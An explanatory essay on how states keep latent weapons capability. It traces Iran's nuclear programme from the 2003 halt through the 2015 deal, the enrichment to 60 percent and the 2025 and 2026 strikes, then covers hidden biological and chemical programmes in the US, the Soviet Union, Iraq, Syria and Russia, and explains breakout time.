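Iran's leaders ordered a halt to the country's nuclear weapons programme in late 2003, when inspectors were asking questions and American troops had recently arrived in Iraq. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, attributes the decision to international pressure and the risk of a military attack.

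In December 2007, American intelligence agencies published the summary of a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by all of them. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by the middle of 2007. A footnote limited "nuclear weapons programme" to warhead design, weaponisation and secret uranium work. This excluded the declared enrichment plant at Natanz, which was then expanding. The agencies also wrote that Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing nuclear weapons, and they thought it could reverse the halt. Many readers nevertheless took the estimate to mean that Iran had given up the bomb.

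In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA found that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. Some activities had continued afterwards, but the agency had no credible indications of any after 2009. It judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills and capabilities. The agency's board then closed the inquiry, which helped the new nuclear deal take effect. Critics objected that Iran had left several questions unanswered.

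The two assessments agree on the main point, that an organised weapons effort existed and ended in 2003. They are less useful for judging what Iran's leaders wanted afterwards, since a government can stop designing warheads because it no longer wants them or because the work has become too dangerous.

### The people and the papers

According to an IAEA report of November 2011, when Iran halted the programme, staff stayed at their posts long enough to write up what each project had achieved, and Iran then cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces. Fakhrizadeh then led a series of successor bodies. The last was a defence research organisation known by its Persian initials, SPND, which he ran from 2011 until assassins killed him near Tehran in November 2020.

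This arrangement kept a group of specialists employed by the state and in touch with one another. Much of their work had other military or industrial uses, so the state could justify it without a weapons programme. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* reports that Iran sought to preserve elements of its earlier weaponisation effort and, after 2003, did some dual-use technical work relevant to it.

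More evidence came from the project's own files, which Israeli agents took from a warehouse in Tehran in a break-in at the end of January 2018. They took about 55,000 pages and a similar quantity on compact discs, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented a selection on 30 April. Most of the papers dated from the Amad Plan and the months around its halt. They described a plan for five warheads and recorded officials discussing in 2003 how to divide the remaining work. Research with a civil explanation could continue openly, and the rest would be kept secret. Iran called the documents fake, and Israel chose which of them outsiders could examine.

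The inspectors found independent evidence for part of the story in 2019 and 2020, when they detected uranium particles at three places that Iran had never declared. In May 2025, after years of unsatisfactory answers from Iran, the IAEA concluded that these sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The agency's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025 (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

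The archive is good evidence that Iran preserved its knowledge, but weak evidence that it went on designing weapons, because so little of the material dates from after 2003. Iran kept the files in an unmarked commercial warehouse and did not hand them over when the IAEA was investigating its past weapons work in 2015, which suggests that it kept them for more than bureaucratic habit. The files would have spared a later team from repeating years of experiments.

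### The ruling against nuclear weapons

Throughout this period Iran publicly renounced the bomb and remained in the NPT. In August 2005 its diplomats told the IAEA that the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had issued a fatwa, a religious ruling, against producing, stockpiling or using nuclear weapons. Iranian officials often cited the fatwa in later years when they denied wanting a weapon.

The ruling is less clear than those citations suggest. Khamenei declared the use of such weapons forbidden in a message to a 2010 disarmament conference in Tehran, one of his best-known written statements on the subject, but did not mention building them. Scholars disagree about whether he ever issued a formal ruling, and a jurist can revise one if circumstances change. No version of the ruling restricted enrichment. Khamenei had been killed by June 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge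 needs 'very strong' verification* (2026), and a jurist's ruling does not automatically bind his successor.

None of this shows that the ruling was insincere. It may have reflected a real objection to nuclear weapons and also suited a government that wanted to be able to build one without doing so.

### What the 2015 deal capped

The most detailed renunciation was the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Iran repeated that it would never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. It also accepted limits that inspectors could measure, in exchange for sanctions relief.

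For fifteen years, the deal capped enrichment at 3.67 percent uranium-235 and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg, counted as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. For ten years, Iran could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that spin the gas to separate the isotopes, and all had to be of its oldest type. It had about 19,000 installed shortly before the deal (Bowen and Moran 2015, *Living with nuclear hedging*). Iran also stopped enriching at Fordow (a plant inside a mountain), disabled the core of the Arak reactor, and shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. American officials estimated that these measures together lengthened breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

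Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access to information and places. It had applied it once before, from December 2003 to February 2006.

The deal left much of the capability in place. Iran put most of the surplus centrifuges into storage under IAEA seal instead of destroying them. It could continue limited research on more advanced models, and its engineers kept their jobs. One section banned several kinds of weapons-design work, including computer simulation of nuclear explosive devices, but inspectors can count centrifuges far more easily than they can detect computer simulations. The deal also could not remove the knowledge that former Amad Plan staff had gained.

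While the talks were still under way, Bowen and Moran expected any lasting deal to leave Iran with some latency and give its programme a legitimacy it had previously lacked. They were right about both, though those drawbacks have to be weighed against a breakout time several times longer. With its stock gone and inspectors in its plants, Iran could still have gone back to the weapons option, but it would have needed more time and the world would probably have noticed.

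### From 3.67 to 60 percent

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the enrichment limits for another year. It then began to exceed them in announced steps, and told the European governments that it would comply again if they made up for the lost trade.

Iran exceeded the limits on its enriched uranium stock and enrichment level in July 2019 and resumed enrichment at Fordow that November. After Fakhrizadeh's killing, parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent, which began in January 2021. Iran went to 60 percent in April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. It said it needed the material for medical isotopes. The IAEA reported in 2026 that the Tehran facility that would extract such isotopes was not processing any uranium targets.

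Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges. This loss of access may have mattered as much as the enrichment, because the IAEA can no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran has. A sneak-out, in which a government uses hidden sites to get a weapon, would require centrifuges that nobody had counted.

Iran slowed its production of uranium enriched to 60 percent in mid-2023 under an informal understanding with Washington, then sped it up again that November. Early in 2024 it diluted a small amount of the stock. Iran could have enriched uranium further, since it had produced very small quantities at 84 percent in January 2023. By October 2023, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, it could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks.

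Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, ruled out the 2015 deal as a basis for a new one because Iran's programme had changed too much (UN News, 2026). A cap on uranium stocks could still lengthen breakout time, but it could not undo the experience Iran's engineers had gained from years of running advanced centrifuges and enriching to levels they had never reached before.

### The American wording changes in 2024

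Until mid-2024, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not carrying out the "key nuclear weapons–development activities necessary to produce a testable nuclear device". In their July 2024 report, they dropped that sentence and said instead that Iran had undertaken activities that left it better placed to produce a device if it chose to.

By then Iranian officials had begun to threaten publicly that an attack could change their policy on the bomb. The new wording suggests that scientists had moved closer to weapons work, but not that they had orders to build anything. In March 2025 the same agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003, though they thought pressure on him to reauthorise it had probably grown.

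This is perhaps the most important change since 2003, because it concerned the half of the capability that Iran had left entirely or almost entirely alone. A stock of enriched uranium becomes much more dangerous when it can be weaponised sooner, even if the stock stays the same. But the public evidence is thin, because the agencies did not describe the activities and outsiders have had to interpret the change largely from a missing sentence.

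### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. The IAEA assesses that the attacks affected seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Its estimate of Iran's uranium hexafluoride stock on the day the attacks began is the last one supported by inspections.

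| Enrichment level | Uranium (kg) | Ordinary civil use |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 | Feed for further enrichment |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 | Power-reactor fuel |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 | Research-reactor fuel |
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 | None that Iran was visibly pursuing |

Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent would be enough for about ten weapons by the IAEA's yardstick if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Iran kept much of it in tunnels at Isfahan, and according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the IAEA and Western powers believed in February 2026 that most of it had survived.

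Inspectors have also never seen Iran's fourth enrichment facility, at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*. The bombing began before they could visit. The IAEA does not know exactly where the facility is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

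Trump declared the programme "obliterated", but Grossi was more careful. According to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*, he called the strikes devastating and said they had considerably delayed Iran's ability to acquire nuclear weapons, but that a country with the necessary knowledge could rebuild. Newsday (2025) reports that in October 2025 he also saw no sign that Iran was actively enriching uranium. The strikes destroyed machinery that had taken years to install, but inspectors lost sight of the uranium that the strikes were supposed to put beyond Iran's reach.

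### Sanctions and a second war

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but the agreement did not last.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had meanwhile used a provision of the 2015 deal that let a party restore earlier UN measures without a veto. Six Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010, which require Iran to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, came back into force on 28 September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Russia and China reject their return. China's representative said at a Council meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, that the resolution behind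 the deal had expired in October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the matter. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Satellite images later showed damaged entrance buildings at the main Natanz plant and a severely damaged heavy-water production plant. Iran also reported attacks on the site of its only working nuclear power station, at Bushehr.

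The heaviest fighting wound down in April. In June the two governments signed a preliminary deal to end the war, and Iran again pledged not to build a nuclear weapon. Grossi responded that this pledge would need "very strong" verification. The nuclear negotiations meant to follow made no progress. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that by 12 November Trump was suggesting he did not need a deal.

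### The position in December 2026

The IAEA cannot give the location, size or condition of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. Its report of 13 November 2026 repeated that, without access, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful use. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited Bushehr in June and again in September but have had no access to the other facilities. They therefore cannot determine whether the 60 percent uranium is still under rubble at Isfahan or Iran has moved it. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance in early 2026.

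The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in twenty years. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had argued that no technical or safety reason prevented inspections and that Iran could not suspend its obligations under any circumstances.

Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack, and that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The security worry has some basis, since military action has twice followed critical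 IAEA findings. It could justify delays and special arrangements for bombed sites, but it is a poor reason to withhold even the written account of the uranium that the IAEA safeguards agreement requires.

Iran was still a member of the NPT at the beginning of December. Lawmakers introduced a withdrawal bill in March, and Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* reports another after the September referral. Parliament was still debating withdrawal on 13 November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, has said that Iran remains committed to not building weapons, and that it may leave the treaty if threats continue.

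### A hedge, a delayed bomb or a bargaining chip

Bowen and Moran described Iran's nuclear policy as hedging, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* applies that term to the whole period since 2003. Two other explanations fit parts of the record.

Iran may have wanted the bomb all along and waited because it feared the consequences. The timing of the 2003 halt supports this, as do the preserved files and the Fordow plant, which Iran built in secret and admitted to only in September 2009. But a state that wanted only the option of a bomb would have behaved the same way for most of this history. The two kinds of state should act differently when fear eases or when the need for a weapon outweighs it. Fear eased somewhat after the 2015 deal, and Iran kept to the enrichment limits, although inspectors were then watching closely. The need became urgent in 2024, as Israel weakened Iran's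 allies and struck Iran itself. Iran edged closer to weaponisation but, as far as American intelligence could tell, did not order a bomb. This is evidence against a determined drive for the bomb, at least up to June 2025.

The other possibility is that enrichment was mainly a civil programme that Iran used to extract concessions. Iran announced its breaches of the deal in advance, raised or slowed production as relations with Washington changed, and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium in 2015. Before an interim deal in 2013, it also kept its stock below a limit Israel had publicly set. Grossi has said that Iran "is not and was not" developing nuclear weapons, according to Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons*. He can hardly have meant the years before 2003, given his agency's findings about that period.

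But a bargaining chip has to be visible, and Iran hid the Amad Plan, its archive and, for years, Fordow. The civil case for enrichment was also weak, as Bowen and Moran pointed out, because Russia supplied the fuel for Iran's power reactor and was to supply it for the next ones. Iran's refusal to give up enrichment is harder to interpret. According to *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a hostile editorial in The Jewish Press, Araghchi called surrendering the uranium a "red line" on 21 November 2026. The refusal could mean Iran values the weapons option above any likely concession. It could also reflect national pride, since Iranian politicians of every faction have treated enrichment as a sovereign right, or it could be a high opening demand.

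Hedging explains more of the evidence than either rival explanation, especially the combination of open enrichment, preserved weapons knowledge and a long refusal to build a bomb. But it fits evidence easily, because almost anything a government does short of building a bomb can count as hedging. Bargaining better explains the timing of many enrichment decisions. The two motives are compatible, because an option to build a weapon gives a government more leverage in negotiations if other governments believe the option is real.

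The verdict applies to the years from 2003 to June 2025. Levite and Dalton think the 2026 war could persuade Iran and others that being close to a weapon is not enough and that they need to have one. Iran has since had a stronger motive to build a weapon and no inspectors at its enrichment plants. But it has lost much of its equipment and has to expect another attack if anyone detects the work.

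## Biological and chemical capability kept in secret under a ban

Iran enriched uranium mostly at plants that inspectors could visit, and hid its warhead work. A government that wants to keep a biological or chemical weapon has more to hide, because the conventions on these weapons forbid stocks of the agent as well as finished weapons. But the agent is easier to hide, because a dangerous quantity can fit on a shelf and the plant that makes it may look like a vaccine or pesticide factory. American intelligence officers and the Soviet, Iraqi and Syrian governments all kept biological or chemical capability they were supposed to have given up, and outsiders took between four years and more than a decade to learn how much.

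### The CIA's toxin

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and on 14 February 1970 extended the decision to toxins, poisons that living things produce. The Army destroyed its stocks. But the Special Operations Division, a small unit at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory in Maryland, had also worked for the CIA since 1952 and kept a store of agents for the CIA's possible use. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the project, and they wrote little down.

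The project surfaced in April 1975, after the CIA's director, William Colby, had repeatedly told staff to report any questionable past activity. Officers then searched the agency's storerooms and found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a small, little-used vault. In *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence*, Colby (1975) told the Senate that the retired branch chief responsible said he had moved the toxin out of Fort Detrick on his own, because it had been very expensive to isolate and there would never be another source. When his superior told him to have the Army destroy the CIA's materials, he passed the instruction on but left out the toxin, which the CIA already had. He and the project officer both said they had told nobody above them.

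The witnesses disagreed about the order. Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, remembered clear instructions to destroy the stock and get out of the business. Nathan Gordon, who then headed the agency's chemistry branch, told the Church Committee, the Senate panel investigating the intelligence agencies, that nobody had ordered him to search out and destroy the toxin. He remembered accepting 5 grams of it, less than half of what was in the vault. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976) includes as an exhibit a draft memorandum that Gordon dictated two days after Nixon's toxin announcement, on a "Contingency Plan for Stockpile of Biological Warfare Agents", so somebody had at least thought about alternatives to destroying the stockpile. Time's *Intelligence* adds that the same storeroom held other poisons, which the agency considered exempt from Nixon's order because they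 were not meant as general weapons of war.

Helms called the episode an aberration, and it was militarily trivial. The United States did dismantle its biological arsenal. But the Biological Weapons Convention had come into force two months before the search, and the American government could not have given a true account of what it held because its leaders did not know. Colby conceded that controls that should have caught this seemed to exist, but nobody had applied them.

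### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), congressional testimony by the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, describes a programme divided among the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a new, nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across the programme, plus a large military test site. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* gives 50,000 staff and 52 facilities for Biopreparat alone. That figure is hard to reconcile with Leitenberg's total, and nobody outside Russia has had the records to resolve the discrepancy.

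Biopreparat made vaccines and other medical products, so it had a real reason to own large fermenters and employ microbiologists. Some of its plants also kept production lines in reserve, ready to make weapons agents if Moscow ordered mobilisation. In peacetime, such a plant could hold little or no forbidden material. The arrangement resembles nuclear latency, except that its weapons purpose was explicit and therefore illegal. Military officers supervised Biopreparat throughout. Slides from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, list a directorate of the Soviet General Staff, which ran the military side, and the commission that oversaw all Soviet weapons development.

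The first public evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible for years. Biopreparat did not run the plant, and the accident did not expose it. Outsiders learned about Biopreparat from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. Kanatjan Alibekov, its first deputy chief until 1992, later moved to the United States and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

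In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were true. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk when the accident happened. In April he ordered an end to offensive research and the closure of test facilities. But until September, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), authorities in Moscow insisted that they had only been developing vaccines and doing other defensive work. American intelligence officials said they had found at least 20 sites for research, production or storage.

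Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to inspect one another. Foreign teams would visit non-military biological sites in Russia first, and Russian teams would then visit similar sites in the West. Visits took place in 1993 and 1994. The process broke down over the military laboratories, which mattered most by then. Russia wanted equivalent access to Western military sites, the three governments could not agree on terms, and the talks lapsed around 1996. Russia has still not opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the programme, conclude that officials did not obey Yeltsin's decree.

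According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the two historians could not say, even after some 900 pages, why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against. It never completed a long-range missile system for delivering them. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the decision was not affected by American disinformation, which one theory holds had persuaded Moscow that Washington was cheating too. The Russian government denies having any stockpile or illegal production, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, but Russia inherited the Soviet laboratories and much of the expertise. Without access to the military sites, outsiders cannot tell whether the programme ended, shrank or continued.

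### Iraq's imports

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its biological and chemical weapons, and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check and destroy what it declared. Iraq admitted to a large chemical arsenal but at first denied having a biological programme. In August 1991 it acknowledged a small amount of military biological research, which it called defensive. It presented its main production plant, Al Hakam, as an animal feed factory.

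Iraq later said it had secretly destroyed its filled biological weapons in the summer of 1991. It still had the Al Hakam plant, its equipment and staff, and the records of the work. UNSCOM inspectors who visited the plant were suspicious but could not prove anything from the buildings, because a fermenter for animal feed can also grow biological weapons agents.

The inspectors made progress by asking foreign companies and governments what they had sold to Iraq. The records showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. Iraq said that the health ministry had ordered far too much by mistake and that rioters had destroyed part of it in provincial stores. About 17 tonnes remained unexplained. In April 1995, UNSCOM told the Security Council that there was a high risk Iraq had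 used the missing material for weapons. On 1 July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons.

Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The Iraqi government, expecting him to talk, admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads, and led inspectors to crates of documents at a poultry farm. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996. Accounting had forced the main admission before Kamel left, though he often gets the credit. Few inspectors can expect to repeat this, because UNSCOM had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and suppliers willing to share their records.

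The same method later misled people. Iraq had destroyed weapons without witnesses and could not document all of the destruction, so some quantities could not be accounted for. By 2003 the American and British governments were treating those gaps as evidence of hidden weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed them in 1991. The missing growth medium had shown that Iraq's declaration was false, but a gap of that sort cannot show whether the material still exists.

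### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Russia and the United States had negotiated the terms. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships carried away in 2014 for destruction. This removed most of a large arsenal during a civil war. But the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the convention, had certified only the destruction of what Syria declared (Al-Bab, 2025).

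OPCW staff spent the next decade comparing the declaration with samples, documents and interviews. They reported 26 unresolved issues and had closed only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The strongest evidence was OPCW investigators' finding that Assad's forces had used sarin in March 2017, three years after Syria had supposedly handed over all its chemicals, and had repeatedly used chlorine. In 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites behind the March 2017 attacks. Syria did not, and in 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before.

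Assad fell in December 2024, and his successors let the inspectors in. Much of what they have learned since is new.

| | Declared under Assad | Found or declared since his fall |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 26 | More than 100 others may have played a part |
| Production facilities | 27, all since destroyed | One more |
| Chemicals | About 1,300 tonnes, all since destroyed | Chemical warfare agents in buried barrels, and a further chemical used to make nerve agent |
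| Munitions | Omitted those found later | Dozens of aerial bombs and rockets |

The bombs and rockets were found in May 2026 at undeclared sites in the north and centre of the country. UN News' *Syria* reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. In June the new government amended Assad's declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites and the munitions. In July the OPCW's executive council restored Syria's vote, which Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) describes as a reward for cooperation. Two months earlier, the OPCW had reported that Syria had not completed any of the steps required in 2020. The members had changed the rule in November 2025 so that the council could restore the vote based on progress alone.

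In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW verification in Syria since 2014. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* points out that these were empty casings designed for chemical agents, so their destruction gives little indication of how much agent remains. In early November inspectors found more equipment that was probably for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

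Some of Assad's omissions may have been mistakes, since his officials drew up the declaration hurriedly during a war. The omission of a production facility and a cache of Ghouta-type rockets is harder to explain as a mistake. Russia, Assad's ally, disputes the findings. Its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, accused the OPCW of dragging out the process and of linking the former government to violations without clear evidence, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). But the OPCW had been reporting gaps in the declaration for years, and the weapons found in May account for some of them.

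Hidden weapons can also outlast the government that hid them and end up outside its successor's control. Syria's new authorities are investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. Land mines, damaged buildings and missing records slow the search. Syria's UN ambassador said that Israeli attacks had at times stopped the destruction work completely, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*.

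### Russia's destroyed stockpile and the Salisbury poisoning

Russia declared almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the largest stock in the world, and in September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed all of it. On 4 March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. The attackers used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed and Russia had never declared. The Skripals survived, but that July a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after exposure to the same poison in a discarded perfume bottle.

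The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had used it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence and charged three of its officers. Russia denied involvement, denied having a Novichok programme and suggested that other countries could have made the agent. Some Western laboratories had studied small quantities, so Britain could not identify the culprit from the chemistry alone. Its case depended on intelligence, the suspects' movements and the lack of anyone else with a comparable motive. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack.

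The OPCW's certificate and the British accusation can both be right. Inspectors watched Russia destroy the stock it listed, but had no way to certify anything it left off the list. An assassination takes so little agent that a laboratory could have made it to order after 2017. The Salisbury attack is therefore poor evidence that Russia kept a reserve for the battlefield, but much better evidence that it kept the chemists, the recipes and an organisation willing to use them.

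In 2018 the U.S. government certified that Russia was violating the convention, citing the attack. After a similar poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, the State Department concluded that Russia "retains an undeclared chemical weapons program", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European countries accused Russia of killing him with a chemical weapon, according to *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a page by FDD, an American think tank that favours a hard line on Russia.

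Reports from the war in Ukraine involve larger quantities. In July 2025 the United States told the OPCW's executive council that Russia had used chemical weapons there, including chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War (United States, 2025). The OPCW has repeatedly confirmed chemical agents in munitions from the front, without assigning responsibility, and Russia denies using them. Chloropicrin is also an agricultural fumigant, so an army could get it without a secret stockpile.

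### Research that its sponsors call defensive

The Soviet Union and Iraq described offensive programmes as defensive research. The excuse was useful because the Biological Weapons Convention allows protective work, and some protective work closely resembles weapons development.

On 4 September 2001 The New York Times reported that the United States had been doing secret work of this kind. The CIA had built and tested copies of a small Soviet biological bomb, with no agent inside, to learn how well the original would spread its contents. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. It had grown only harmless bacteria there. The Defense Intelligence Agency also planned to recreate a genetically altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to check that the American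 vaccine worked against it.

The Bush administration said that all three projects were lawful. They involved harmless substitutes, empty casings or the small amount of agent required for a vaccine test, and nobody planned to use any of it as a weapon. The government also had reason to worry, given what Pasechnik and Alibekov had revealed about the Soviet programme, and a country that is not allowed to study a weapon has to guess how to protect people from it.

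The copied bomb is the hardest to defend. The convention's separate ban on means of delivery designed for hostile use has no exception for protective work. Critics argued that a working copy of such a bomb was forbidden whatever its builders wanted to learn. The government answered that a device built for a test was not designed for hostile use. According to the newspaper, Clinton administration officials had disagreed about whether the bomb tests were legal.

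A broader objection was that other governments could not have known the purpose. The United States had not listed the projects in the annual declarations that convention members exchange, and in July 2001 it had rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the convention. If UN inspectors had found a hidden fermentation plant and copies of a biological bomb in Iraq, hardly anyone would have accepted that they were for defence. Leitenberg later made a similar argument with James Leonard, who had negotiated the convention for the United States, and Richard Spertzel, a former UNSCOM inspector. They warned that threat assessment could amount to weapons development, and that other countries would certainly see it that way.

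Under the treaty's wording, the government had the stronger case for the plant and the vaccine test, but a doubtful one for the bomb. Its lawyers could judge the projects only because they knew what they were for. A foreign government would have seen a secret plant and a bomb, and had to take the explanation on trust. Declaring the work in advance would have removed much of the suspicion, but officials feared it would also reveal to an enemy where American defences were weak. That risk is real for vaccines, but smaller for disclosing that a test plant exists.

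Even research meant only for defense leaves people with dangerous skills and materials. Weeks after the newspaper report, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the Army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

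### Official judgements on compliance

The most detailed public judgements come from the U.S. government, a rival of some of the countries it judges. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) includes entries on biological weapons for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The department has said for several years that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programmes, which both countries deny. Its statements on China are more guarded. According to The Washington Times (2025), the 2025 report says that China ran an offensive programme from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s and that nobody ever verified its dismantling. China says it never had such a programme.

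American officials also worry about Chinese research on drugs and toxins that could have military uses. In an earlier report, the State Department could not decide whether this work violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. Other governments had much the same uncertainty about the American projects in 2001. The department also assesses the United States in these reports and routinely finds it in compliance.

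## Measuring how far a state is from a weapon

When governments accuse one another of keeping biological or chemical weapons, they argue about whether a programme exists, and rarely about how long it would take to produce a weapon. In nuclear cases, officials routinely estimate that time. American officials have said publicly how many months, weeks or days Iran would need, but the figure is nearly always breakout time, which covers only getting enough material for one bomb.

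### What breakout time counts

Breakout time is how long a state's working centrifuges would take to turn its stock of enriched uranium into one significant quantity at weapons grade, about 90 percent uranium-235. An analyst calculates it from the size of the stock, how far it has been enriched, and the number and performance of the working centrifuges. *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy* (Eisenstadt 2023) specifies that the state does this openly, in plants it has declared, and notes that turning the material into a weapon would take additional time. The figure also leaves out missiles, the units that would operate them, and the time leaders take to decide.

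How close a state is to a weapon depends greatly on how enriched its uranium stock is. Natural uranium contains about 140 kg of other uranium for each kilogram of uranium-235. At 60 percent enrichment, that falls to less than 0.7 kg, and at 90 percent to about 0.1 kg. A plant that starts with 60 percent uranium therefore has very little left to remove.

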